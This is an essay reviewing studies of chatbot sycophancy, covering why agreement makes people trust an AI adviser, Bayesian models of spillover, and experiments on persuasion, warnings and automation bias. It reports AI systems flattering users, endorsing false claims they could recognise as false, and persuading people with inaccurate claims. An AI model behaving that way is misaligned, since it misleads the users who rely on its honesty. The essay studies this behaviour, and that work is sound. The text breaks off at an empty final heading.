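Marks and colleagues attribute their findings to the halo effect, the tendency for a good impression of someone in one respect to raise judgements of them in others. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 as a "constant error" in ratings. If this happens to Ruth, she likes the chatbot because it took her side, and then thinks better of its economics because she likes it. Psychologists have also found that people tend to like others who share their attitudes, which they call similarity-attraction.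 This would explain why Ruth likes the chatbot, though liking an adviser isn't the same as thinking it competent.

The other explanation is that people treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, whether or not they feel any warmth toward the adviser. If Ruth is confident that she was right about her sister, she will think an adviser who agrees with her got that question right too. Marks and colleagues describe earlier work by Boorman and colleagues in which people judged financial assets while watching others do the same. They gave each other credit for agreeing, and marked each other down for disagreeing, before anyone knew the answer. Even once they knew it, they gave a lot of credit for correct judgements they had shared but hardly any for correct judgements they had disputed.

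Zhang and Rand tested whether people discount opponents because they dislike siding with them. If so, enough money should overcome the dislike. Some participants could earn at most a cent for an accurate final rating and others up to ten dollars, but the higher stakes didn't significantly reduce the bias. Democrats seem to have sincerely believed that Democrats were better at the task, although Republicans had been marginally more accurate in the pilot study. When participants heard that the other side had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons, they revised their view substantially.

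This suggests that like-minded advisers have an advantage because people believe they are more competent, and that evidence can correct this belief. The mediation analysis in Marks and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. Once the analysis accounted for competence ratings, political agreement had no further effect on how much a source influenced people. A halo effect is still possible, because a sincere belief about competence can start as a warm feeling.

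### How much should five agreements count?

Suppose an adviser is either reliable, and right 80% of the time on any yes-or-no question, or unreliable, and right 50% of the time. Ruth thinks the two are equally likely. She has opinions on five such questions and is 90% sure of each.

A reliable adviser agrees with her if they are both right or both wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. An unreliable adviser agrees half the time. Each agreement multiplies the odds that the adviser is reliable by 0.74 / 0.50, or 1.48. Five agreements in a row multiply the odds by about 7.1, which raises the probability that the adviser is reliable from 0.50 to 0.88.

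The adviser now tells Ruth that a rent cap would reduce the number of flats built, a claim to which she had given a probability of 0.50. Before the five agreements, hearing this would have raised her probability to 0.65, the average of 0.8 and 0.5. After them, it raises her probability to 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.5, or about 0.76. The extra 0.11 is far spillover. It comes entirely from agreement about other things, and Ruth has applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout.

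The effect depends heavily on her confidence in her own opinions. If she were only 60% sure of each, a reliable adviser would agree with her 56% of the time, and five agreements would raise the probability that it is reliable to just 0.64. Its opinion on the rent cap would then move her to 0.69. Someone who feels 90% sure but is right only 60% of the time will trust an agreeable adviser far more than the agreement justifies.

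*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) presents a formal model in which people judge how accurate a source is by comparing its reports with their own reasoning. Small biases in that reasoning can lead to large differences in which sources people trust, and can make them overconfident in their own reasoning. Hearing from a wide range of sources doesn't necessarily help, because people use the same biased reasoning to judge all of them.

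The example also treats reliability as a single trait that carries over from sisters to housing. If being right about one were no evidence of being right about the other, Ruth's starting point for the rent cap would stay at 0.65 however often the adviser had agreed with her. People seem to be somewhere in between. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that when people's estimate of an AI's accuracy on one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate of its accuracy on the next, different task was 3 to 4 points higher. At that rate, the adviser's word would move Ruth to about 0.69 instead of 0.76.

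A quarrel is a poor test of accuracy because no later event will show who was right about the loan. Ruth is partly learning from the chatbot's verdict whether it shares her values. That could be a good reason to ask it about the next family problem, but it gives her little reason to believe its estimate of how many flats a city will build.

### Adding a sycophant

The larger flaw is that both of Ruth's imagined advisers answer without regard to what she thinks. Suppose she also considers a third kind, a sycophant that agrees with everything she says and knows nothing about rent control. She thinks all three are equally likely, so at first the adviser's word on the rent cap would move her belief to 0.60.

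The sycophant is certain to agree with her all five times. A reliable adviser would do so with a probability of 0.74 to the fifth power, or about 0.22, and an unreliable one with a probability of about 0.03. After five agreements, the probability that the adviser is a sycophant has risen from 0.33 to 0.80, and the probability that it is reliable has fallen to 0.18. Its word on the rent cap now moves her belief only to 0.55, so being agreeable has reduced its influence.

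An adviser that agreed four times and disagreed once would be much more persuasive. This kind of sycophant never disagrees, so a single disagreement shows that the adviser isn't one, and its advice would move Ruth's belief to 0.71.

She doesn't need to be very suspicious for this to happen. If she splits the remaining probability equally between reliable and unreliable advisers, five agreements lower the weight she gives the adviser's word if she starts out thinking there is more than about an 11% chance of a sycophant, and raise it if she starts below that. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, a suspicious user similarly stopped learning from a bot that flattered her most of the time, but she had more trouble with one that flattered her only occasionally.

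Experiments can test whether people hold such a suspicion and act on it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one.

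In their first experiment, both the right and the wrong chatbot agreed with each participant in two of the first four conversations and disagreed in the other two, so the difference between the groups came from the chatbot's record of accuracy and not from how often it agreed. Participants who got feedback noticed that the wrong chatbot was often wrong, but they couldn't tell why. They thought it about equally likely that it was making mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. Ruth would have similar trouble working out why her chatbot agreed with her, and she gets no feedback about her sister or rent control.

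### A sycophant that knows the answer

The sycophant in the example knows less than a real one. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) distinguishes going along with someone's opinions from "dishonest" sycophancy, in which a model endorses a false claim that it can recognise as false. Such a model could give the right answer but gives the wrong one because of what the user said, so it should answer correctly when the user has expressed no view. This fits Naveed and Fain's finding that sycophancy did not measurably reduce accuracy when questions gave no hint of the user's view.

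Suppose, then, that the sycophant is right 80% of the time about anything on which Ruth hasn't expressed an opinion. The adviser's word on the rent cap would move her belief to 0.70 before any agreements and to 0.79 after five. The agreements still make it likely that she is talking to a sycophant, but that no longer matters for this question. They also nearly rule out the unreliable adviser, which would probably have disagreed with her at some point.

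This argument supports trusting an agreeable chatbot only if Ruth doesn't know much about the chatbot to begin with. If she already knows that it is right about 80% of such questions, sycophant or not, she should move to 0.80 whether or not it agreed with her about her sister. Any extra weight she gave it because of the quarrel would be a mistake.

All of this assumes that the chatbot has no information about her view, such as an earlier complaint about her landlord. On a question she has never touched on, a sycophantic chatbot may deserve a good deal of trust, but its praise of her is no reason to trust it more.

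### Assistants that happened to agree

Experiments with AI show both of the reactions in the example. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) is the closest match to the like-minded strangers. In this study, 1,000 people in the UK discussed a controversial subject, such as higher taxes on the rich or whether space exploration is worth the money, with an assistant based on GPT-5. The researchers assigned the assistant a side at random, so whether it agreed with a particular person was a matter of chance. It wasn't sycophantic in the sense of adapting its opinion to the user's.

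People rated the assistant as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive the closer its position was to their own. The correlations were modest, at 0.20 to 0.23 for competence and 0.24 to 0.29 for trust. Like Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the study had no neutral assistant for comparison.

The researchers also made half of the assistants outgoing and half reserved. Reserved people rated the reserved assistant as less competent and less trustworthy than outgoing people did, while both groups rated the outgoing assistant equally well. This fits an inference from agreement better than a general attraction to similarity, which should have led reserved people to prefer the reserved assistant. Ruth would think an adviser who shares her opinion has got something right, but sharing her shyness wouldn't give her that reason to trust it. A halo effect would also produce the higher ratings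 for warmth, so the experiment can't completely separate a halo from an inference.

People also misjudged what had influenced them. They found agreeing assistants more persuasive, but their opinions moved further towards assistants that disagreed. Part of that shift may be a statistical effect, because people who give a strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, which looks like persuasion by an assistant that disagreed. Either way, a high rating for persuasiveness is weak evidence that an assistant has changed anyone's mind. Participants also rated the assistants only on the subject under discussion and weren't asked whether they would trust them about something else.

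People don't always want an adviser that reaches their own conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 people about their values, then showed them how three AI advisers would handle eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. The first adviser recommended the option that best fit the person's values and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third argued from the person's own values but recommended the other option.

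That last adviser was the most popular, with 40% of choices, 8 percentage points ahead of the one that matched on everything. For Ruth, it would be a chatbot that took her boundaries seriously and then suggested that she call her sister. The researchers inferred each person's preferred option from the questionnaire, so some people may not have felt that the adviser was contradicting them. When participants imagined using the same advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted by about 13 points towards the one that matched on everything, although no adviser was consistently the favourite. Full agreement seems to matter more when people choose an adviser for future tasks than for the current one. That would make spillover more likely, but the study measured which advisers people chose, not whether they believed them.

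### Assistants that came round to the user's view

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot always began with a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. One version then visibly adapted to that opinion by arguing only for the person's side, while another kept giving both sides. Each version came in a complimentary style, with phrases like "You're absolutely right!", and a neutral style.

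When the chatbot complimented users, it seemed less authentic if it switched to their side than if it stayed balanced, scoring 3.55 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale. In the neutral style, the chatbot that switched seemed more authentic, at 4.09 against 3.71. One man who got both compliments and agreement compared the chatbot to a "yes man" and wrote that "you tend not to take them seriously". Another, whose chatbot switched to his view without praising him, thought it agreed because he "was making good points".

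The second man in the two-adviser example mistakenly took agreement as a sign that he was right, when the chatbot had instructions to agree with whatever he said. A plain tone seems to have hidden sycophancy that was noticeable when it came with compliments.

The effect on trust is less certain than the effect on authenticity. It comes from a statistical analysis in which the chatbot's behaviour changed how authentic it seemed, and authenticity predicted trust. Other effects in the same data worked in the opposite direction. Compliments gave people more of a sense of human contact, and a chatbot that took their side annoyed them less, both of which went with more trust. The difference in style was also hard to notice, with participants rating the complimentary chatbots at 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones at 4.81. Because this difference was so small and the interaction only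 just reached statistical significance (p = 0.033), the reversal needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it much.

Carro's study from two years earlier found a backlash against much cruder sycophancy. In it, 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They first gave their own answer, then consulted either the standard ChatGPT or a version instructed to agree with them. After the first question, they could stop using it. Of the 50 people with the standard version, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version.

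The study's design was rather unfavourable to flattery. Carro acknowledges that the agreement was highly exaggerated, and the study excluded 70 further people, including any whose sycophantic chatbot had put accuracy ahead of agreement. It is also unclear whether people objected to the agreement itself. Their ratings of the sycophantic chatbot fell significantly only in the group that learned the correct answers and so could see its errors. In the other group, 16 people followed the chatbot to the end, but 15 of them called it unreliable, mostly because it kept agreeing with them. Following it required little of them, since it advised them to keep the answer they already had.

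These backlashes seem to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which people trusted an affirming AI more than a critical one. The studies made different comparisons, but they also differed in how easily people could recognize the agreement as empty. Someone who asks when Napoleon died wants to learn something, so repeating her own guess is obviously useless. Sun and Wang's participants saw the chatbot give both sides and then drop one. Ruth asked for a verdict on a story only she had told, and the chatbot agreed with her from the start. Its compliment on how hard she had thought about her boundaries might make her wonder, but she has little else to help her judge whether it agreed because she was right or because she was the one asking.

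## Does a trusted, agreeable source persuade people on other questions?

Ruth may think better of the chatbot because it took her side about her sister. That changes her view of rent control only if it makes the chatbot's arguments about rent control more persuasive to her. People can think well of an adviser without being persuaded by it, so this step needs its own evidence. The most direct test used political speeches instead of chatbots. Speakers lost influence over people's economic views by disagreeing with them about something else, but they gained little or nothing by agreeing.

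### A trade deal and an abortion stance

*Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi, 2024) surveyed about 6,500 Americans. The main experiment was about the CPTPP, a free trade agreement that includes Japan, Canada and Australia but not the United States. People first gave their view on abortion, then read a short passage from a political speech and said whether they supported joining the agreement.

Some people read only advice to join, which promised growth, new jobs and lower prices. Others read the same advice from a speaker who also said either that the law should ban or strongly discourage abortion, or that it should allow abortion without restriction. Another group read no speech. Bonomi repeated the design with a speaker who advised staying out.

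On average, respondents were more confident that they knew the best policy on the social issues in these surveys than on the economic ones. Similarly, Ruth has a firm view of the quarrel but is less sure of her view on rent control.

Support for joining fell by 13 percentage points when the advice to join came with an abortion stance the reader opposed. It rose by 2 points when the reader shared the stance, which could easily be chance. The advice to stay out produced the same pattern. Readers who opposed the speaker's abortion stance were 20 points more likely to support joining than people who read that advice alone, while readers who shared that stance differed by less than a point.

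Readers who disagreed with the speaker about abortion sometimes moved against the speaker's advice rather than just ignoring it. On its own, the advice to join the deal raised support by only about 2 points, but these readers ended up 11 points less supportive than people who had read nothing. The advice to stay out was much more persuasive. It cut support by about 48 points on its own, and still cut it by more than 27 points among readers who opposed that speaker's abortion stance.

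Bonomi also checked whether the abortion stance worked by changing how people saw the speaker. Reading the anti-abortion passage alone did not change people's views on the trade deal. In a follow-up, some people read both passages but learned that they came from two unrelated speakers. Among people who supported abortion rights, the anti-abortion passage then changed support for the deal by less than 1 point, compared with an 11-point drop when both passages came from one speaker. The effect therefore depended on the source, so a link in people's minds between abortion and trade can't explain it.

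Party loyalty doesn't explain much of the effect either. In the follow-up, all participants were told that the speakers belonged to no party, and in the main experiment independents reacted at least as strongly as everyone else.

A second experiment replaced the trade deal with a plan to cut income taxes and raise VAT, a tax on purchases. The speaker either presented the plan alone or also called for a ban on adoption by transgender people. Opponents of the ban were 8 points less likely to support the tax plan when the speaker endorsed the ban. Supporters of the ban were no more likely to support the plan, and the estimate for them was slightly negative.

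The spillover also went in only one direction. Disagreeing with a speaker about trade or taxes had no clear effect on people's views of abortion or transgender adoption. Bonomi suggests this is because moral views are more fixed and more closely tied to identity. If so, a dispute about family loyalty could affect how Ruth takes advice about housing, but she would be unlikely to change her mind about her sister because of a dispute about housing.

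### Why agreement gained so little

If people treat agreement as evidence of good judgement, as in the earlier example of the five agreements, a speaker who agrees with them should be more convincing on other questions, and one who disagrees should be less convincing. Bonomi shows that someone who reasons consistently can't show one effect without the other. When a reader doesn't know the speaker's view of abortion, how convincing they find the speaker's trade advice is an average over the views the speaker might hold. So if learning that the speaker disagrees would make the advice less convincing, learning that the speaker agrees must make it more convincing.

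The size of the reward depends on how likely the reader thought disagreement was. If that probability is *p*, then

gain from agreement = loss from disagreement × *p* / (1 − *p*).

Bonomi asked some people who had read only the advice to join whether they thought the speaker shared their view of abortion. About 40% of those who guessed said the speaker probably didn't. If *p* is 0.4, a loss of 13 points implies a gain of about 8.5. The measured gain was 2.4 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 2 to a gain of 7.

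That prediction misses fairly narrowly. If readers had put the chance of disagreement at one in three, the predicted gain would be 6.4 points, which the data can't rule out. The advice to stay out is harder to reconcile with consistent reasoning. Even at one in three, the 20-point penalty implies a reward of about 10 points, but the measured reward was less than 1, with a margin of error reaching about 7. So the experiments can't rule out a small reward, but they do rule out one as large as consistent reasoning would suggest.

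Bonomi suggests that moral disagreement feels like an attack on the reader's group, which makes people more conscious of belonging to that group and leads them to move away from whatever the other side seems to favour. Agreement doesn't feel like a threat, so it causes no matching reaction. Bonomi proposed this explanation to fit the results, so they can't also be used to test it.

It is hard to know how far this applies to Ruth. The speakers stated their positions in a few lines of text, knew nothing about the reader, and did not comment on anything the reader had done. Ruth might feel more goodwill toward a chatbot that tells her she acted well than toward a stranger who gives an opinion on abortion, because the chatbot is talking about her. But if her case works like these experiments, the chatbot's agreement gives it little extra influence over her view of rent control, while taking her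 sister's side could have reduced its influence considerably.

### Telling a reward from a penalty

Support for the trade deal was 15 points higher among readers who shared the speaker's abortion stance than among readers who opposed it, but about 13 of those points came from the penalty for disagreement. When the advice was to stay out, nearly all of the gap came from that penalty. If Bonomi had compared only these two groups, readers could have wrongly concluded that agreement about abortion makes people 15 points more likely to follow advice on trade.

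Without a neutral arm, a study can't show whether agreement made a source more persuasive or disagreement made it less so. That doubt applies to both Marks and colleagues' study of like-minded strangers and Eder and colleagues' study of opinionated assistants.

If agreeing with users makes a chatbot more persuasive on other subjects, then a flattering chatbot can move its users further than a neutral one could, and making it less sycophantic would reduce that influence. If agreement has no such effect and disagreement makes a chatbot less persuasive, the flattering and neutral chatbots would be equally influential, and a chatbot that told users they were wrong would lose influence. An honest assistant would then be less persuasive on every later question, including those where it was right.

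A neutral arm doesn't completely solve the problem because, as Cheng and colleagues noted, people may take neutrality as quiet approval. In Bonomi's survey, most of the people who guessed the speaker's view on abortion assumed it matched their own. If people assume the same of a neutral chatbot, comparing it with a flattering one will understate the reward, since the neutral group will already have received part of it. Researchers can check for this by asking the neutral group what they think the AI's opinion is.

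### Agreement from a source people distrust

In 1957, the psychologist Walter Weiss reported that a source with a bad reputation gains influence on one issue by sharing its audience's opinion on another. Despite the apparent contradiction, this may be consistent with Bonomi's finding. Agreement could make a distrusted source more influential by reducing that distrust, without giving it any advantage over a source that people had no reason to distrust.

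An older experiment suggests that such penalties may not last. Hovland and Weiss (1951) presented identical texts as coming from trusted or untrusted sources. People discounted the untrusted material at first, but over time they tended to stop connecting the content with its source. A person who dismisses a chatbot's argument today might therefore remember the argument later but forget why she dismissed it.

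If agreement mainly reduces distrust, it should matter most for people who are already wary of chatbots. Ruth asked one for advice about her family, so she probably isn't one of those people.

### Flattery, and being listened to

Flattery from computers could win people over long before computers could hold a conversation. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people played a game in which they thought of an animal and a computer tried to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. Each player received one of three kinds of feedback. Flattery from the computer had much the same effects as flattery from a person.

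Flattery mostly affects mood and liking. According to a Hiroshima University paper on computers' messages, earlier research found that flattery lifts people's mood even when they know it is untrue, and makes them like the flatterer and rate the flatterer's work more highly. People also accept suggestions and requests more readily from someone they like, unless the flattery is so blatant that the motive is obvious. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) reports a related experiment in which people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different one.

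Doing someone a favour doesn't require believing them, though. Ruth might agree to fill in a survey for a chatbot she likes and still think it is wrong about rent control. A much larger experiment measured beliefs and tested whether a source becomes more persuasive when people think better of it.

In *Listen for a change*, a field experiment with 1,485 Americans, trained canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes on unauthorised immigration. The researchers separately randomised whether canvassers told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether they listened attentively and without judgement to the participant's opinions. They measured attitudes straight after the conversation and again five weeks later.

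The canvasser's story reduced prejudice and changed people's views on policy, and the changes lasted. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and led them to think more about what they heard. According to The Varsity's *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025), it also raised trust and made people less defensive. But the story was just as persuasive without good listening.

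Listening improved people's opinion of the canvassers, as agreement is supposed to do, but it had no detectable effect on persuasion, even though the sample was large enough to detect the effects of a ten-minute story. This is some evidence against the idea that trust makes an agreeable source more persuasive. The study didn't test spillover, though, because the canvassers listened rather than agreed, and they listened and persuaded on the same subject.

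### Affirmation might make people more open-minded

Research on self-affirmation suggests a different outcome. The theory, which the psychologist Claude Steele proposed in the 1980s, is that people resist unwelcome evidence partly because accepting it would damage their view of themselves as sensible and decent. Someone who feels secure about that in one part of life can more easily accept being wrong in another. In a typical experiment, people spend a few minutes writing about a value that matters to them, then read evidence against something they believe or do. Those who did the writing often judge the evidence more fairly, although the effect doesn't appear in every study.

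A chatbot that tells Ruth she handled her sister well might have a similar effect. Suppose she has campaigned for rent control, and the chatbot then tells her that rent control can reduce the supply of flats. She may find this easier to consider because she has just heard that she is a thoughtful person. Her view of rent control could therefore change because the chatbot agreed with her about her sister. That would count as far spillover, but the change might be an improvement.

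Trust and affirmation would have different effects. If the chatbot's agreement makes Ruth trust it, she should give more weight to whatever it tells her, whether the argument is good or bad, but a newspaper making the same case should be no more persuasive to her than before. If its agreement affirms her and so makes her less defensive, she should be more open to good arguments from any source. Trust should matter most on questions where she has no view, such as the vaccine, and affirmation where she has something to defend.

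Flattery may not work like the writing exercise, which usually reminds people of something they value without telling them they won an argument. Cheng and colleagues found that people told they were right were less willing to apologise over that same question than people told they were wrong, which doesn't look like openness. The listening experiment is also some evidence against the idea, since listening made people less defensive but no easier to persuade.

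### A spoken conversation about feminism

An experiment on AI persuasion seems at first to show that sycophancy makes no difference. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on an 11-point scale. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o about it for up to 12 minutes. The researchers told one version of the AI to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, told another to maintain that it had gone too far, and gave a third no position. A control group recorded their own opinions without talking to an AI. Everyone then answered the question again.

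Compared with the control group, the version arguing "not far enough" moved people about 1 point towards its position, and the version arguing "too far" moved them about 0.4 points towards its own. The version with no assigned position moved people about 0.4 points towards "not far enough".

The researchers then had another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether the AI had been sycophantic in each of the 452 transcripts. They counted a conversation as sycophantic if the AI reinforced the user's opinion without really challenging it, which could include disagreeing so gently that the user's position went uncontested. By this standard, GPT-4o was sycophantic in 98% of conversations when it had no assigned position and in 87% when it had one.

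Sycophancy was not significantly associated with opinion change. But people who had sycophantic conversations felt more in agreement with the AI, felt better about the conversation and found the AI more persuasive.

However, the lack of an association between sycophancy and opinion change is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect. The researchers randomly assigned the AI's position but only observed its sycophancy. An AI may be more agreeable with some people than with others, and those people may also differ in how readily they change their minds. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy, so the comparison also rests on a small group. The estimated difference was close to zero, but the margin of error was about half a point either way, which is larger than the whole effect of two of the three versions of the AI.

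The analysis of sycophancy may also have missed an effect on persuasion. In the main analysis, a positive number meant a move towards "too far". If the sycophancy analysis used the same scale, sycophancy could have helped both opinionated versions persuade people, and the two effects would have partly cancelled out. The researchers found that the association didn't depend on people's starting opinions, but they don't report testing whether it depended on which side the AI took.

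The sycophancy and the persuasion also concerned the same subject. Someone could see the AI's politeness about feminism as no reason to change their views on feminism, but still trust it more about housing because of that politeness.

### Warning people about the source

Two experiments tested the reverse case by making people more suspicious of an AI before it tried to persuade them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk each of 2,144 Americans out of one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. One was that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Each conversation lasted three exchanges.

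Before the conversation, some people read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. A stronger version added facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Others read an even-handed warning that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts, and the rest saw no warning.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strong warning it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. The strong warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. The even-handed warning, a general reminder that AI is fallible, made no detectable difference. People seem to have reacted to the idea that the AI was on the other side.

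People who had seen the strong warning wrote more and argued back more than the unwarned group. The AI still persuaded many of them, and there was no sign of the backlash that Bonomi found after the advice to join the trade deal.

This experiment shows that people's beliefs about an AI's loyalties can change how much the same model persuades them. It tested only whether an AI becomes less persuasive when people think it leans against them. No group read that ChatGPT leaned towards their own party, so the experiment can't show whether an AI that seems to be on someone's side persuades them more than one with no known leaning.

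In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. The warning did not mention political parties. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, one of them on housing and zoning policy, the warning reduced persuasion by 48%. Telling people exactly which view the AI would argue for had no clear additional effect.

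That result seems to conflict with the failure of DiGiuseppe and Robison's even-handed warning. Perhaps people forgive an AI for errors its makers are trying to correct but resist one that may be trying to manipulate them. The experiments also differed in subject matter, since one was about correcting economic misconceptions and the other was mostly about changing political attitudes.

The warning about manipulation halved persuasion, but trust in generative AI fell by less than 1 point on a 100-point scale, which was not a significant drop. The trust question was about AI in general, so people may have trusted the particular chatbot less. Even so, measuring only trust in AI would have missed a large change in influence. Conversely, Ruth might come to trust the chatbot more without being any more persuaded by its arguments.

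Agreement could make a chatbot more persuasive by preventing suspicion. If the chatbot has just agreed with her, Ruth has less reason to wonder whose interests it serves, and she may never argue back as the warned participants did. But most participants in these experiments who weren't warned didn't seem very suspicious anyway, so agreement would have little suspicion to remove.

In Bonomi's experiment with the advice to join, the gain from agreement was about a fifth the size of the loss from disagreement. If the same ratio held for an AI whose persuasiveness drops by 28% to 48% when people distrust it, agreement would increase its persuasiveness by 5% to 9%. An answer that normally moves opinion by 10 points would then move it by less than 1 extra point. This is only a guess because the experiments are so different, but it suggests that the effect on Ruth's view of rent control could be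 real and still be very hard to detect.

### Small talk before the pitch

Some evidence suggests that friendly conversation on one subject can help persuasion on another. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan chat with an AI that urged them to eat more healthily. In three of the four groups, a second AI called Yuu joined the conversation as a fellow listener. Yuu was sceptical at first. It was persuaded halfway through in two of these groups and stayed sceptical in the third.

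In one of the groups where Yuu changed its mind, participants first had a friendly five-turn chat with it about exercise, sleep or cleaning. Yuu had instructions to be empathetic and to talk about itself. These participants changed their attitudes to eating by 0.43 points more, on a five-point scale, than people who watched Yuu change its mind without chatting with it first. Rapport built on a different subject therefore had a significant effect.

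The group that chatted with Yuu changed about 0.27 points more than people who faced the persuading AI alone, but the difference was not significant. Without small talk, adding Yuu produced slightly less change than leaving it out, though that difference was not significant either. The small talk may have offset the drawback of sharing the conversation with a sceptical stranger. Comparing only the two groups in which Yuu came round would not show this, because it leaves out the people who faced the AI alone.

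The design also differs from Ruth's case because one AI was friendly and a different one did the persuading. People warmed to Yuu and then followed its example, which is closer to being influenced by a friend's reaction to a salesman than to trusting the salesman. Yuu also didn't show friendliness by telling people they were right about something.

### What makes AI persuasive

Larger studies find that AI persuades mainly by supplying information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Models told to provide facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion on a 100-point scale.

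Deep canvassing and moral reframing, which depend more on rapport, were less persuasive than the basic instruction. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the other person's experiences and listens without judgement. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Giving the model personal information about the user, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, made it less than half a point more persuasive on average. Training had a larger effect, and two versions of GPT-4o released about seven months apart differed by more than 3 points.

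In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages written at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared. People who talked to the restricted AI gave lower ratings for how understood they felt, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as far.

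None of the AIs in these studies began by taking the user's side on another matter, so the studies don't rule out a role for prior agreement. They do suggest that if Ruth's view of rent control changes, the main reason will be the information in the chatbot's answer, whatever she thinks of its verdict on her sister.

In the later study, inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People's sense that an AI or human persuader had lied or made things up was also nearly unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation, with a correlation of 0.05.

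## Do users check an assistant less once it has agreed with them?

People are bad at spotting a chatbot's false claims just by reading its answer, so catching them depends largely on looking things up. Suppose a chatbot agrees with Ruth about her sister, then wrongly tells her that rent caps always halve the number of new flats. If she checks the claim, she may find the mistake. But if the earlier agreement has made her stop checking, she may go on believing the claim, even though the chatbot argued no better than it would have otherwise.

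Checking takes effort, so it makes sense to check only some answers. Roughly, a check is worthwhile if the effort is less than the harm of staying wrong, multiplied by the chance that the answer is wrong and the chance that checking would reveal the error. If the chatbot's agreement lowers Ruth's estimate of the chance that it is wrong from 30% to 23%, a check becomes about a quarter less valuable to her. She should stop checking the answers that were barely worth checking before and keep checking the rest.

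A user may look up what a chatbot tells her about a vaccine whether or not it flatters her, because a mistake could make her ill. A mistake about rent control would hardly affect her, since her opinion won't change the law. She may never have checked answers like that, in which case flattery can't make her check them less.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

Automation bias means that people accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, even when the output is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in software, describes two kinds of error this bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. Ruth makes an error of commission if the chatbot gives her the wrong gap between two vaccines and she books accordingly. She makes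 an error of omission if it doesn't mention that the vaccine is unsuitable for people with her condition and she doesn't think to ask.

Omissions may affect a user's wider views more than false statements do. An answer on rent control could leave out existing tenants and still be accurate in every sentence, so someone who looked up each claim would find the problem only if they also noticed what was missing.

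*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, credits the idea of automation bias to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. Researchers first described it in aircrews who relied on automated cockpit systems, and later in medicine. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease care, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the mistaken diagnoses of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) that software had made from heart tracings.

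*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These gaps include the help that radiologists got from correct suggestions as well as any harm from wrong ones. The system also gained its credibility by being right, rather than by agreeing with people.

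*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Several of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Ruth's situation with rent control is closer to that of the online workers.

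### Who checks a chatbot's answers

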